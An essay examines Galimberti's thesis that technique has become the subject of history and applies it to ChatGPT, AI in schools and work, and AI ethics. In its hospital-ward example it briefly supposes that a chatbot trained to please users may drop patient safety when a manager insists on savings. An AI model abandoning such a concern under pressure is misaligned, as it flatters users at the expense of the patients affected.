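# Umberto Galimberti on artificial intelligence and ChatGPT

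## Galimberti's thesis that technique has become the subject of history

Umberto Galimberti (born 1942) is an Italian philosopher, psychoanalyst and newspaper columnist. His best-known claim is that technique, which most people regard as a tool, now sets the course of events, and that human beings work in its service. He developed this claim fully in *Psiche e techne* (Psyche and Techne), published in 1999, more than twenty years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone who applies his theory to artificial intelligence (AI) is therefore using one he built around other machines, including the atomic bomb, the television and the office computer.

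Galimberti comes from Monza, near Milan, and took his philosophy degree at Milan's Catholic University in 1965. As a student he met the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers, whose work he later translated into Italian, according to Lanza and Abrahão (2025), in *Umberto Galimberti*. He has been a member of the International Association for Analytical Psychology, the professional body of Jungian analysts, since 1985, and became professor of the philosophy of history at Ca' Foscari University in Venice in 1999, according to the Festival della Mente's speaker biography, *Umberto Galimberti*. He has been emeritus there since 2015. He writes for the daily *la Repubblica*, lectures at festivals, and has a larger audience than most academic philosophers. His standing among specialists is less secure. Lanza and Abrahão note that a recent sixteen-chapter volume on Italian philosophy of technology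 never mentions him. Blečić (2024), in *Umberto Galimberti, L'etica del viandante*, a review of his 2023 book, notes that he has been publicly accused of appropriating other people's ideas. In the two essays in the journal *Phainomena* that summarize his argument, he does name most of the thinkers he draws on.

### From missing instincts to a form of rationality

Galimberti's argument begins with instinct, which *Man in the Age of Technology* defines as a fixed response to a stimulus. A grazing animal, for example, does not recognize meat as food but eats hay as soon as it is offered. Humans, he says, have no such responses and survive only by acting on their surroundings. He dates the beginning of humanity to the moment when an anthropoid picked up a stick to reach a fruit. In his view, the lack of instincts also makes people free to choose, because their biology does not determine what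 they do.

In *Man in the Age of Technics*, Galimberti credits the German anthropologist Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) with documenting this idea, but finds it already in Plato's *Protagoras*. There, the careless Epimetheus gives every natural endowment to the animals and has none left for humans, so his brother Prometheus has to help them.

The claim is too strong if taken literally, since newborn babies suck and grasp without being taught. But Galimberti needs only a weaker version, that humans have too few fixed responses to live by them alone. On that version, human nature was never complete before people had tools. He therefore rejects the common view that technique is neutral and only its use matters. If people have always depended on technique to live, a change in technique changes them, whatever they use it for.

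Galimberti's meaning is not obvious from the word "technique", and translators have added to the difficulty by rendering the Italian *tecnica* variously as "technique", "technics" and "technology". He explained the term most clearly in a 2014 interview with the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, at a Brazilian university. There he distinguished technology, meaning machines, from technique, a type of rationality that consists in reaching the greatest objectives with the least use of means. His example was the mobile phone, which was once large and did one thing but is now small and does a thousand. Anything that does not fit this rationality, such as love or pain, counts as a disturbance from the technical point of view. He also described a distinguished-looking man on a train who talked to a young harpist about her art for half an hour, to her evident pleasure, and then asked her where the business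 in it was.

*Man in the Age of Technics* defines technique more widely, to include both the rationality and the technologies themselves. Together these make up what Galimberti calls the apparatus, the whole system of technical procedures and organisations in which people live and work. The difference matters because the ministries, firms and laboratories in an apparatus can act, unlike a way of reasoning.

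### How a means turns into an end

Technique has been with humans from the start, but Galimberti argues that it became dominant only recently because its scale changed. In Aeschylus's *Prometheus Bound*, the Chorus asks whether technique or nature is stronger, and Prometheus answers that technique is far weaker than necessity. This was true for the Greeks, whose ploughs opened soil that closed again behind them. The change began in the seventeenth century, when Bacon, Descartes and Galileo stopped contemplating nature and started testing hypotheses about it by experiment. Galimberti thinks that nature, which once surrounded the city, is now an enclave inside it.

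Galimberti argues that the growth of technique has created a different situation, using Hegel's principle that enough change in quantity becomes a change in quality. A man who plucks out one or two hairs still has hair, but a man who plucks out all of them is bald. Marx applied the principle to money, and Galimberti follows Marx's argument step by step.

Galimberti's reasoning can be illustrated with a baker, though the example is not his. The baker wants to feed the neighbourhood and treats money as one of several means to that, since the miller might accept bread for flour. If money becomes the only way to get flour, premises and labour, the baker must obtain it before doing anything else. Soon, which loaves to bake, and whether to bake at all, depends on what brings money in. Feeding the neighbourhood was the end and has become a way of earning, although nobody decided to value money above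 bread.

Galimberti argues that technique now has the role that money has in this example. It has become the universal condition for achieving any aim, so obtaining it comes before every other aim. Computing power, though not an example he used, fits the same pattern. A hospital, an army and a film studio have different aims, but all of them may first need to obtain processors.

Galimberti takes his historical evidence from Emanuele Severino (1929–2020), the Italian philosopher who is his most direct source for this step. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was the technical equal of the United States and had put the first satellite into orbit, and its collapse was unthinkable. By the 1980s it had fallen far behind, and Mikhail Gorbachev was pleading with Ronald Reagan not to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Communism could reach its goal only by technical means, so when the means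 failed, the goal became unreachable. Galimberti dismisses the usual explanations, poverty and the lack of political freedom, because he holds that humanistic reasons never cause historical collapses. He asserts this without adequate support, since two dates at which technical strength and political survival happened to match cannot establish it. The case does illustrate well the narrower point that two powers with opposed ends had to pursue the same means, and that the one that fell behind could not simply pursue its own ends more slowly.

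### The functionary and the end of humanism

Galimberti concludes that once technique is the aim that comes before all others, the subject of history "is no longer man, but technique". He uses "subject of history" to mean whatever sets the direction of events. People become functionaries, valued for carrying out the tasks the apparatus prescribes.

In Galimberti's account, a functionary is responsible for doing the task well and answering to a superior, but not for the purpose of the task. Good and bad have come to mean well done and badly done. He calls the people in a landmine factory workers rather than criminals, because they would happily move to a food company for double the pay, which shows how little the product has to do with the job. He also does not blame the clerks of an Italian bank that became involved in arms deals with Saddam Hussein.

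Galimberti applies the same analysis to those in power. In his account, politicians look to the economy before they decide anything, and investors look to the available technical resources, so parliaments represent decisions they no longer make. In the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos interview, he called Mussolini, Stalin and Hitler figures of humanism, in the sense that men still decided things then, and said that Barack Obama, president at the time, could not decide. His own example of air traffic control complicates this picture, because ten radar controllers can halt all air traffic, while an ordinary strike needs 80 or 90 per cent of a workforce. So although functionaries have less say over purposes than citizens once had, they have more power to stop things.

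Galimberti thinks the older vocabulary for describing people no longer works here, and his main example is Marx's word "alienation". A worker can be alienated only if he has a self to return to and an opponent to take it back from, and Marx's worker had both. The functionary has no master to oppose, since owners and workers must meet the same requirements of efficiency. He draws his identity from his function and no longer experiences his condition as a loss. The words "individual", "freedom" and "truth" also need revising, and efficiency becomes the test of what is true.

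Galimberti takes from Friedrich Nietzsche the definition of nihilism as the lack of an aim and of any answer to the question "why?" He applies it to technique, which he says works without promoting a meaning or offering salvation. Lanza and Abrahão also trace to Nietzsche the idea that every advanced culture rests on a concealed slavery, which Galimberti uses to argue that technique offers freedom only inside the apparatus. He takes from Martin Heidegger the observation that people who see nature technically see it as raw material, so that they see a forest as furniture and a river as electricity. He also shares Heidegger's worry that calculating thought, which works out means, is the only kind of thinking still in use.

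### Whether technique directs history

Even if the baker's story is entirely true, it shows only that anyone who wants anything must also want money, not that money decides what happens. The argument about technique has the same gap. Everyone needs drinking water to do anything else, but it doesn't follow that water directs history.

Galimberti comes close to conceding this. He writes that technique becomes an end "not because technique proposes something to itself" but because people cannot reach their own ends without it. On this account, only people have purposes. In 2014 he said that technique is not an entity, and a few answers later that it wants itself and its own development, whatever the condition of human beings. These statements cannot both be literally true, and a form of rationality does not want anything. Blečić objects that personifying technique breeds helplessness, and asks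 whether it was not people who created technology and who still control it.

Her question does not refute Galimberti's thesis, because the argument works without personifying technique. If several states or firms compete, and those that put technical efficiency second tend to lose, the survivors will eventually be those that put it first, whatever they originally wanted and even if no one intended the outcome. Galimberti himself provides the elements of this argument in the Soviet case and in his remark in the 2014 interview that technique is fiercer than morality. Morality, he said, allowed for forgiveness, while a person who fails to be efficient and productive drops out of the technical system and so out of society. On this reading, "subject of history" describes a process of selection, and the thesis is a much stronger claim than that everyone needs technique.

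It also becomes a matter of degree, since competition is harsher in some places than others and rivals sometimes agree on limits. Galimberti tends to write as if there were no exceptions. He says that in the technical age people must do whatever they can do. His example is human cloning, which he says nobody planned and scientists merely found to be possible. The example is awkward because many countries have banned reproductive cloning in humans.

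A more serious difficulty lies in *Man in the Age of Technology* itself. Galimberti opens by declaring that technology has already become the true subject of history, but some ten pages later he writes that the time for a technological takeover "has not come yet", because economics still controls science and only research with a prompt return gets funded. He argues that research would have overcome malaria and AIDS in Africa long ago if usefulness to human beings had been the criterion. He expects techno-science to break free "very soon" because it is more rational than economics, which is still driven by the human passion for money. But being more rational does not give science its own source of funding. He adds that nobody could control science anyway, because no authority knows as much as the scientists do. This confuses understanding with control, since a finance ministry can close a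 physics institute without understanding its research. Blečić suggests treating capitalism as the dominant system instead, and on the evidence about malaria that seems the better description.

The remaining thesis is that people still choose their ends, but competition keeps narrowing the options. How far it narrows them has to be established case by case. For AI, the question would be what a firm, a school or a government would lose by refusing it.

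### His public statements from 2018 to 2024

Galimberti had many occasions to address AI. In February 2018, before a talk at the Filosofarti festival, he warned against filling schools with computers while neglecting literature in an interview with VareseNews (2018), a local news site in Lombardy. He returned to the festival in March 2019 to lecture on prejudice in Busto Arsizio, as reported in VareseNews' *Umberto Galimberti a Filosofarti* (2019). In spring 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, he spoke to *Corriere della Sera* about young people and the future, according to MOW's *Umberto Galimberti ha stufato*, a hostile column that complains he always says the same thing. On 5 September 2023 *La Stampa* printed an extract from his new book on the ethics of the wayfarer, his proposal for acting without a fixed goal. In the extract, Galimberti (2023) writes about the "technological universe"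 in general. He also appeared at the Trento Film Festival in 2024, and PlanetMountain's *Trento Film Festival 2024* (2024) includes a photograph of him there.

None of these statements is known to be about AI. Searches in Italian and Portuguese found no direct remark by Galimberti on AI or ChatGPT. The searches did not cover television, so he may well have made some. For now, a view of ChatGPT attributed to him is extrapolated from what he wrote about computers, phones and broadcasting.

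## ChatGPT and the difference between calculation and thought

ChatGPT answers almost any question fluently, and people usually take fluent speech as a sign that someone is thinking. It is therefore a harder case for Galimberti than a telephone or a television. He has no known remarks about ChatGPT, so readers have to infer his view from what he said about other machines.

In his 2014 interview with the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, Galimberti said that his mobile phone holds a concentration of human intelligence greater than his own knowledge, and that he can use it without possessing the technique behind it. He therefore credited the phone's intelligence to human beings, which fits ChatGPT fairly well, since its abilities come from an enormous body of human writing. But engineers can explain how a phone works, while nobody can yet explain in detail how a large language model arrives at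 a particular answer.

Galimberti's 2023 remarks to *Corriere della Sera*, as quoted by MOW, are less closely related to the subject. He said that children who play with digital devices from the age of six or seven lose the ability to write, including good handwriting.

### Heidegger's two kinds of thinking

The best idea Galimberti draws on here is the distinction between calculating and meditating thought in Heidegger's *Gelassenheit* (1959, roughly "letting be"). Calculating thought works out how to reach a result from given conditions, while meditating thought asks what something means without aiming at a result. A couple wondering whether to have a child might add up the cost of a nursery and a larger flat, or ask what it would mean to be parents. Calculation in Heidegger's sense doesn't require numbers, so a general planning a campaign is also calculating. Heidegger thought people need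 both kinds of thought.

Sola applies the distinction to AI in *L’intelligenza artificiale tra metabletiche della conoscenza e rischi epistemologici*. She cites Heidegger's remark that "science does not think", which she takes to mean that science loses its radical questioning when absorbed in technical problems. Heidegger was talking about human scientists, and his distinction is between ways of thinking rather than between people and machines.

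Galimberti also said in the 2014 interview that technical rationality lets him understand what is useful and necessary, but not what is good, beautiful, true, holy or just. These values differ, because calculation can settle some questions of truth, such as those in arithmetic, but it is hard to see how it could settle any about holiness.

He also gave the example of saying "I love you". Technically, he argued, those words are enough, but in life there are thousands more to say, all of them technically redundant. ChatGPT complicates this example because it can write a long love letter in seconds, and OpenAI sells subscriptions to it. Galimberti could answer that the redundant words have become useful as a product. But then nobody could recognize technical reason by the kind of language it produces.

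### A hospital ward as a test case

Suppose a hospital manager asks a chatbot to staff a 24-bed ward at night for the least money. The hospital requires one nurse for every eight patients, so the ward needs three. A nurse costs €200 a night and a care assistant €120, so three nurses cost €600. If the manager relaxes the rule and replaces one nurse with an assistant, the cost falls to €520, saving €29,200 a year. When the manager asks whether the hospital should do this, the chatbot advises against it, because two emergencies at once would leave no nurse for the other patients, and a frightened patient might wait a long time for help.

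Someone who denies that this advice came from thought could mean that machines only follow procedures, that they find ways to reach goals but do not choose the goals, or that they lack the body and feeling that give a word like "frightened" its meaning. People easily confuse these claims, but different evidence is relevant to each.

### Whether machines only follow procedures

Sola describes AI as a set of precise instructions, carried out in an order that someone has programmed. This description fits the roster, which ordinary software could have produced decades ago by comparing combinations of staff, but it fits the advice poorly. A language model breaks text into small pieces, gives each possible next piece a probability, adds one of them to the text and repeats. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts human writing well, and further training favours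 answers that score highly. Every step is arithmetic, but no programmer wrote a rule about night nurses. Sola herself notes that machine-learning systems learn from data without new programming.

So the claim is true of the arithmetic but explains little about the answer. Brain cells likewise obey the laws of chemistry whether a person is calculating or meditating.

Mathematics provides a stricter test. In a 2026 booklet from the institute that interviewed Galimberti, Fortes and Cocco argue that AI's acceleration is hardest to deny in mathematics, because results have to pass through proof, error, correction and validation. They cite the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who reported being deeply impressed by OpenAI's model GPT-5.4. Earlier, in July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for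 the world's best school students. One was the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean too.

Checking such a proof means following a procedure. In principle, so does finding one, since a program could try every possible sequence of lines until it reached a valid proof. But even a proof of 100 lines with only two options for each line would have 2 to the power of 100 candidates, a number with 31 digits. AlphaProof must have had some way of telling promising steps from hopeless ones, which mathematicians usually call insight. It learned this skill from the proofs it found while attempting millions of other problems, not from rules written by its engineers.

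If the claim means that machines cannot find a proof unless someone has told them the steps, AlphaProof refutes it. AlphaProof also counts against a related view of the Italian philosopher Carlo Galli, quoted by Lelio Demichelis, that AI's predictive function tends to replicate the present in the future and remove every discontinuity. Galli's view is plausible for a system that uses old records to predict which patients will miss appointments, but much less plausible for AlphaProof, which solved problems written for a new competition.

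### Whether machines can have ends

The claim about ends is closer to Galimberti's view that technique works without aiming at anything. The ward manager chose the aim of saving money, and the roster served it. But the chatbot's advice added a second aim, patient safety, which the manager had not mentioned.

Aims like this come partly from training. Companies that build chatbots have people rate answers, then train the model to give more of the kind the raters prefer. A model trained this way can bring up patients' safety in a case no rater saw. But a model that has learned to please its users may also drop the aim if a manager insists on savings.

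Such models have ends in the modest sense that learned tendencies guide what they do in unfamiliar situations. The companies that trained the models chose these ends. But Galimberti cannot use this to separate machines from people, since he says much the same about people. His functionary does not choose the purpose of the work. In 2014 Galimberti described scientists in the same way. He said they study one amino acid for twenty years or a protein for ten, without setting out to cure cancer, and would answer "I don't know" if asked about the goal. In his view, any benefit to humanity is a result of the procedure rather than its aim.

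A nurse does have aims that the hospital never gave her, such as getting home to her children. The chatbot has no home to go to, but this difference in how the two live does not show that they reason differently.

### Whether words need a body

The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris bases the difference between humans and machines on the body, specifically the skin, according to an article in the online magazine Doppiozero. Skin is where an organism meets the world and feels it. A machine covered with artificial skin would still lack the need that drives an organism to survive, choose and desire, so on this view it would have no ends of its own. Galimberti's 2014 remarks suggest a similar view, since he places love, feeling and pain in the "world of life", outside technical rationality.

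Neither AlphaProof's success nor training on people's ratings bears on this claim. Proving a theorem about whole numbers does not require having felt fear, and a model could become better behaved without feeling anything. Some philosophers, however, dispute the assumption that AI systems feel nothing.

The claim matters less for the ward than it first appears. Many people blind from birth know that orange is closer to red than to blue because they have learned it from how others talk. A chatbot can likewise learn from nurses' writing that frightened patients ring the bell repeatedly and that being alone makes the fear worse, so it could give the manager excellent advice. If Ferraris is right, though, the chatbot would have no concern for the patient. Some would say this makes its words meaningless, and others that the words have their usual meaning but no feeling behind them. Testing the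 chatbot's answers cannot settle which view is right.

### What could count against the distinction

Galimberti can reasonably reply that the Olympiad proofs and the chatbot's advice are both still calculation. The Olympiad gave AlphaProof fixed targets, and Lean supplied an exact test of success. Heidegger denied that science thinks, so he would have had no reason to be surprised that a machine did well there. The chatbot's training also aimed at a measurable result, higher ratings. Demichelis quotes Galli's view that technical rationality "is not all of reason", and that there should also be thinking that reflects on this rationality and is not satisfied with it. A better roster, or even good advice about the roster, is not yet reflection on why a hospital should count care as a cost.

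This reply is consistent, but if an answer counts as calculation because someone asked for it, then no answer from ChatGPT could ever count as thought. That makes the distinction a matter of definition rather than a discovery about ChatGPT. The same criterion also excludes most human thinking, including that of ethics committees and newspaper columnists such as Galimberti, who work to deadlines.

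Some philosophers accept that consequence. In *L'IA pensa. E noi?*, written two months after ChatGPT's release, Manzotti (2023) argued that AI had not learned to think like people, and that people had stopped thinking like persons. He mostly blamed philosophers. Galimberti had made a similar point in 2014. Following Heidegger, he said it was unsettling that the world was becoming a great technical apparatus, more unsettling that people were not ready for it, and most unsettling that they had no alternative to calculating thought. On this reading, ChatGPT sounds human because so much human talk was already calculation. This is probably the most interesting use of Galimberti's thesis, but it makes the thesis mainly about people. He also still has to show what the alternative looks like.

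Questioning an aim without being asked to could be a sign of meditating thought. Suppose the manager had asked only for the cheapest roster, and the chatbot had replied that the savings would harm patients too ill to complain. One such reply would prove little, since human writing is full of similar remarks. But if a system questioned aims across situations unlike any in its training, even when doing so lowered the score it had been trained to raise, it would be hard to argue that it only works out how to achieve the aims it is given. Anyone who still called this calculation would have to appeal to what the system feels, and so rely on the claim about the body.

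### Floridi's agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher known for his work on information, also denies that ChatGPT is intelligent. According to DISF, an Italian website on science and religion, his February 2023 paper *AI as Agency without Intelligence* argued that ChatGPT separates acting from intelligence, because it can work out a response without being intelligent. DISF adds that intelligence traditionally included the capacity for judgment. It also says that a culture obsessed with measurement overrates what it can calculate, which is close to Galimberti's own view.

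But an agent in Floridi's sense does not need a mind. In 2004 he and Jeff Sanders proposed that an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. A simple thermostat meets only the first condition. A hospital system that redraws the roster overnight, and adjusts its method in response to how often staff are ill, could meet all three. For Galimberti, such a system would be one more part of the apparatus. Floridi's account is more useful for describing AI because it lets the hospital ask what this particular system did on a particular night.

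It shares a weakness with Galimberti's, however. If solving the hardest problem at a mathematical Olympiad does not take intelligence, it is unclear what would, and the word could end up meaning whatever machines still lack. Floridi has since offered a more definite view, presented in *L’AI dà risposte, serve chi fa le domande* (Giacopelli, 2026), that AI supplies answers and people are needed to ask the questions. The Olympiad fits this view, since people wrote the problems and AlphaProof solved some of them. But machines have posed some questions since at least the 1980s, when Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated conjectures about networks of points and lines. The mathematician Fan Chung published a proof of one of them in 1988.

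## Human obsolescence and dependence on machines, at school and at work

Galimberti has said far more about the people who use machines than about the machines themselves, and much of it concerns schools. In February 2018, before a lecture on sentimental education, he warned that if we fill schools with computers and neglect literature, "goodnight". In VareseNews' *Galimberti e il nichilismo attivo* (2018), the remark ends an answer about feelings, and out of that context it sounds like an ordinary complaint about screens.

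Galimberti distinguishes impulses, emotions and feelings. Impulses are natural, and emotions are partly natural and partly cultural. Feelings are entirely cultural, so people have to learn them. Ancient societies taught them through myths, and he thinks people now have to learn them from literature. Readers learn from it what love is in its various forms, and what grief, boredom and despair are.

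He gave a fuller explanation four years earlier, in Crosato's *Manca il pensiero sul futuro* (2014). Miguel Benasayag, who had worked with a psychiatrist to set up a counselling service for young people, told him that many of them said they felt bad but answered "I don't know" when asked what was wrong. Galimberti concluded that they could not name their pain and did not know what course it would take, and that not knowing what they were suffering from caused further anguish. In *L'incuria dell'emotività* (2023), he added that literature supplies mental maps that show ways to bear pain, though they may not show a way out of it.

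It is plausible that people learn to tell their feelings apart and learn what usually follows from them, but the claim that they learn all their feelings is too strong. Small children cry when a parent leaves, and people miss a dead friend whether or not they have read novels.

In the Crosato interview, Galimberti also called the replacement of books with tablets a tragedy. He argued that a reader has to imagine the scene and is in that sense the author of every book he reads, while someone watching television or a computer only receives images. This objection doesn't easily apply to ChatGPT, whose users have to write and read, but it does apply to a pupil who has the chatbot write an essay and hands it in unread.

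His 2023 essay appeared about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, but the machines he mentions in it are computers. He wanted full-time schooling without work placements, with philosophy and English from the first year of primary school, and thought professional skills could wait until university. The books he said pupils need more of include mathematics and science as well as art, history and literature, so he was not asking for less science.

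### Anders and the Promethean gap

Galimberti's idea that people fall behind their own inventions draws heavily on Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German philosopher who published the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (The Obsolescence of Man) in 1956. Anders argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine, feel or answer for, and he called this distance the Promethean gap. For example, a bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people in a morning, which is more than anyone can grieve for. Lecture slides by Stefano Isola quote Anders's comparison with utopians, who cannot produce what they imagine, whereas "we cannot imagine what we have produced".

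Anders also thought that people feel outdated beside their products. In 1942 he visited an exhibition of machines in California with a friend and noticed the friend hiding his hands behind his back. Anders thought he was ashamed of how clumsy his hands were compared with the precise machines. A student may feel the same shame when ChatGPT writes a better essay in ten seconds. This shame comes from performing worse than machines, whereas the Promethean gap is an inability to imagine what the machines will do, which can remain even in someone who outperforms them.

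In his 2014 interview with the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, Galimberti illustrated the gap by saying that Anders wrote to the pilot who dropped the bomb on Hiroshima to ask what he had felt on pressing the button, and the pilot answered, "Nothing, that was my job!" Anders's best-known letters about Hiroshima, however, were exchanged with Claude Eatherly, who commanded the weather plane, not the bomber, and was tormented by guilt for years. Galimberti may have had another airman in mind, but Eatherly's case suggests that the gap is not equally wide in everyone, and that taking part in a technical operation does not always deaden a person to its results.

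Galimberti gave his own version of the gap in a lecture to 1,200 people in Varese in February 2024. He said that the Greeks chained Prometheus to a rock for giving humans technical knowledge, but that today our capacity to make things already exceeds our capacity to foresee the consequences. The lecture is also the nearest he is known to have come to discussing AI. VareseNews' report, *Dall'antica Grecia all'IA, l'Io e il Noi di Umberto Galimberti* (2024), mentions AI in its headline, and a reader, Marco Pippione, listed it among the themes Galimberti had covered in a letter to VareseNews. Galimberti probably did talk about AI, but neither the report nor the letter quotes him on it.

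Galimberti's version is weaker than Anders's. Foresight is a kind of knowledge, so better forecasts, including those made with AI, could improve it. But a general who knows exactly how many people a bomb will kill may still feel nothing about their deaths.

Galimberti said that he can use his mobile phone without commanding its technique, and that technique has already overtaken what any individual can know. Technique had exceeded individual knowledge long before phones. Few people in a medieval town could have made the lock on their own front door, but this did them no harm as long as the town had a locksmith. The danger comes when nobody has the skill any more, perhaps because a machine has taken over the work through which apprentices used to learn it.

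Galimberti tends to conflate the fears that people might lose their skills, their ability to recognise what they feel, and their role at work. These losses can happen separately. For example, a translator could keep all her skill and sensitivity and still have no clients.

### Loss of skill

In 2023 Galimberti complained that children who start on digital devices at six or seven can no longer write. Whether an AI tutor does similar harm probably depends on how pupils use it. Suppose two classes use a chatbot for algebra homework for a term. In the first, the teacher makes pupils attempt each problem before they ask for a hint. In the second, pupils copy the chatbot's answers. The second class may well hand in better homework but do worse in an examination without the chatbot, because copying gave them no practice in solving equations.

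Researchers could compare such classes, but the comparison would not quite test what Galimberti feared. He was talking about years of use from early childhood and, in 2018, about what computers displace from the timetable. A pupil could become very good at equations with a chatbot's help and still never read a novel.

Maurizio Ferraris, who holds that machines have no ends of their own, disputes that this dependence is new. In his chapter of *La scuola che cambia*, by Mariani, Cresta and colleagues, he argues that writing, which Galimberti defends against AI, was itself the first artificial intelligence, and the most autonomous, since it needs neither electricity nor supercomputers. Plato made the same complaints about writing that people now make about AI. In the *Phaedrus*, a king predicts that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop exercising their memories. Ferraris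 thinks the complaints have some basis in both cases.

Galimberti could reply that a book does not write the pupil's homework. A pupil who copies from an encyclopedia must at least find the right passage, while ChatGPT composes a new one on request. Ferraris concedes much of this. He admits that pupils use AI to cheat and that people remember a text better if they wrote it themselves, though he remarks that nobody needed the MIT experiment to find that out. He even says that schools bought thousands of tablets before realising that they did not suit the classroom.

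Ferraris recommends a principle from Umberto Eco, that the computer is a stupid machine for helping intelligent people. Anyone who uses AI must already know something, or it will only increase their ignorance. In his best example, Ferraris put his own books from the last five years into one file and questioned an AI about them. He says the AI never gave him an idea, but it did show him connections and contradictions he had missed.

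This worked because he had written the books, and a twelve-year-old has no comparable body of writing. Ferraris's principle therefore largely supports Galimberti's wish for pupils to read and write a great deal before they depend on a machine.

### Loss of feeling

No trial found so far tests whether pupils who use AI become worse at recognising their feelings. Some research does cover the other half of Galimberti's claim, the benefit of literature. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Other researchers repeated the experiment with more people and did not find the effect. Their result is discouraging, but reading a few pages in a laboratory is a poor test of what ten years of reading at school can do.

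A proper test could have some classes spend two hours a week on novels and others spend the same time with an AI tutor, for several years. Psychologists could compare the groups using existing questionnaires for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings.

One of the young people who answered "I don't know" in Galimberti's 2014 account could now describe the trouble to ChatGPT and get a likely name for it in seconds. Galimberti could reply that they also didn't know how the pain would develop, whereas a reader of *Anna Karenina* follows jealousy for hundreds of pages and sees what it does to a person. That is a good answer, but only for pupils who read the novel, and Galimberti was already complaining in 2014 that people had stopped buying books.

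### Loss of a role

In January 2024 Galimberti lectured to architects and engineers in Verona for the centenary of their professional bodies. According to Veneto Economy's *L'evoluzione delle professioni* (2024), he argued that people could once tell who someone was from what that person did. Now, he said, the technical apparatus calculates people's possible actions in advance and prescribes how to carry them out. Their actions therefore reveal the apparatus and not the person, who has become what Galimberti calls a functionary.

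The other speakers brought up AI. Matteo Limoni, the president of Verona's engineers, feared that technical development could overwhelm the intellectual professions and take away their creativity, leaving them to pursue only efficiency. An engineer in that position keeps his job and salary but loses the chance to put anything of himself into the work. Galimberti means this loss, more than unemployment, when he talks about human obsolescence.

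Software engineers may have gone furthest in relying on machines. Many now have an AI write code, and they direct and review its work instead of typing the code line by line.

A high share of machine-written code does not by itself show that engineers write less. Suppose an engineer used to contribute 100 lines a day and now contributes 2,000, of which an AI writes 90 per cent. The engineer still writes 200 lines, twice as many as before. Directing the AI also does not sound like the work of a functionary, because a person who decides what a program should do has more say over its purpose than one who types it in.

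Galimberti's worry applies more strongly to reviewing. Hardly anyone can read 2,000 lines closely every day, so an engineer who has to review that much will end up approving some code without fully understanding it. His phone was a milder case, because a specialist somewhere understood each part of it. There may be no such specialist for this code. If engineers lose the skill of reading code for lack of practice, they will still be called reviewers but will no longer be able to do the job.

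Galimberti attributed people's lack of a role to medicine as well as machines. In 2014 he told Crosato that medicine had kept a third generation in competition for power. Grandparents held on to power, parents waited for them to step aside, and the parents' children counted as "young" until forty, although he thought people were most creative between 15 and 30. He said he had turned down two extra years of teaching to make room for others. His account suggests that when a firm hires few young people today, older people staying in their jobs may be a cause as well as AI.

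### The charge of lament and repetition

The MOW columnist who attacked Galimberti in 2023 rejects all of these warnings. He describes Galimberti as incapable of surprise and says he mutters the same soup of Nietzsche and Heidegger at every appearance. He answers the remark about handwriting with the example of his grandmother, who had a thoroughly traditional upbringing and still wrote a shaky "A" that looked like a "D". He denies that young people are fragile or disoriented, and argues that they want to repair the environment and the world of work and do not need their elders' approval.

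The criticism that Galimberti laments is only partly fair. When VareseNews asked him in 2018 whether he was still pessimistic, he said that optimism was mental laziness and that "to hope" is a passive verb, because it leaves open what people do in the meantime. He praised a minority of young people, no more than 10 per cent by his estimate, who know that they live in dark times and act anyway. He calls this active nihilism, and it is close to what the columnist says young people want. The example of the grandmother also proves little, since Galimberti could answer that she needed more schooling rather than less tradition.

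The charge that Galimberti repeats himself is harder to answer. In 2014 and again in 2023 he listed the same six Greek gods, with the same meanings, to explain how people once learned their feelings. In Verona he said that the age of technique requires us to rethink the individual, freedom and truth, which he had already written in his essays. He also gave much the same verdict on tablets in 2014, computers in 2018 and digital devices in general in 2023. He can reply that his warning is still true and that schools kept buying computers. But a chatbot that gives a pupil hints needs a different verdict from one that writes the pupil's essay, and to make that distinction he would have to look at how each class used it.

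## Whether ethics can govern artificial intelligence

Galimberti doubts that ethics can set limits on AI for millions of people, as laws and company policies do. In the extract from *L'etica del viandante* (The Ethics of the Wayfarer) that *La Stampa* printed in September 2023, Galimberti (2023) wrote that from Plato until the age of technique, people decided what to do based on an ideal of what they ought to do. Now, he argued, they make things first, and ethical judgment has to come after the effects. He has made no known remarks on AI laws, a pause in AI research or control of AI companies. Others in Italy were more hopeful. *Intelligenza Artificiale* (Cnr Edizioni, 2023), which the National Research Council's press published in May of that year, includes a document on how a pluralist society can reach a shared ethics.

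For Galimberti, ethics guides action towards ends, so people choose a purpose and then look for the means. Technique has no final purpose and only produces results, which people use to produce more results. So many people contribute that the results add up to something nobody intended or could have foreseen. By the time anyone asks whether a thing is right, it already exists. In a 2014 interview with the Brazilian institute IHU, he said that ethics becomes "pathetic" in the face of technique and can only plead with people not to do what they are able to do.

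Image generators fit this description well. Their developers wanted to turn captions into pictures. Some pupils used such tools to make fake nude photographs of classmates, and legislators later wrote laws against it.

But ethics can still have power when it comes late. Drivers died for decades before governments made them wear seat belts, and the laws still saved lives. Galimberti answers that the laboratory now covers the whole world, so an experiment can have effects that nobody can undo. This is true of only some AI decisions. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers. But if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot recall them.

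### His case against intention and responsibility

In *O Ser Humano na Era da Técnica*, an essay published in Portuguese, Galimberti (2015) argues that European law grew out of Christian morality, which judges people by their intentions. A court, for example, punishes a planned killing more severely than an accidental one. He thinks judging intentions is little use when an action could have devastating effects. In the case of the atomic bomb, he thinks its destructive power matters, not why Enrico Fermi and his colleagues developed it.

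Immanuel Kant tried to base morality on reason alone, and held that we must treat human beings as ends and never merely as means. Galimberti objects that this leaves everything else available as a means, including air, water and animals. His objection shows that Kant's rule is incomplete, but the rule can still protect people. For example, it would count against a company that used a chatbot to trick lonely customers into spending money.

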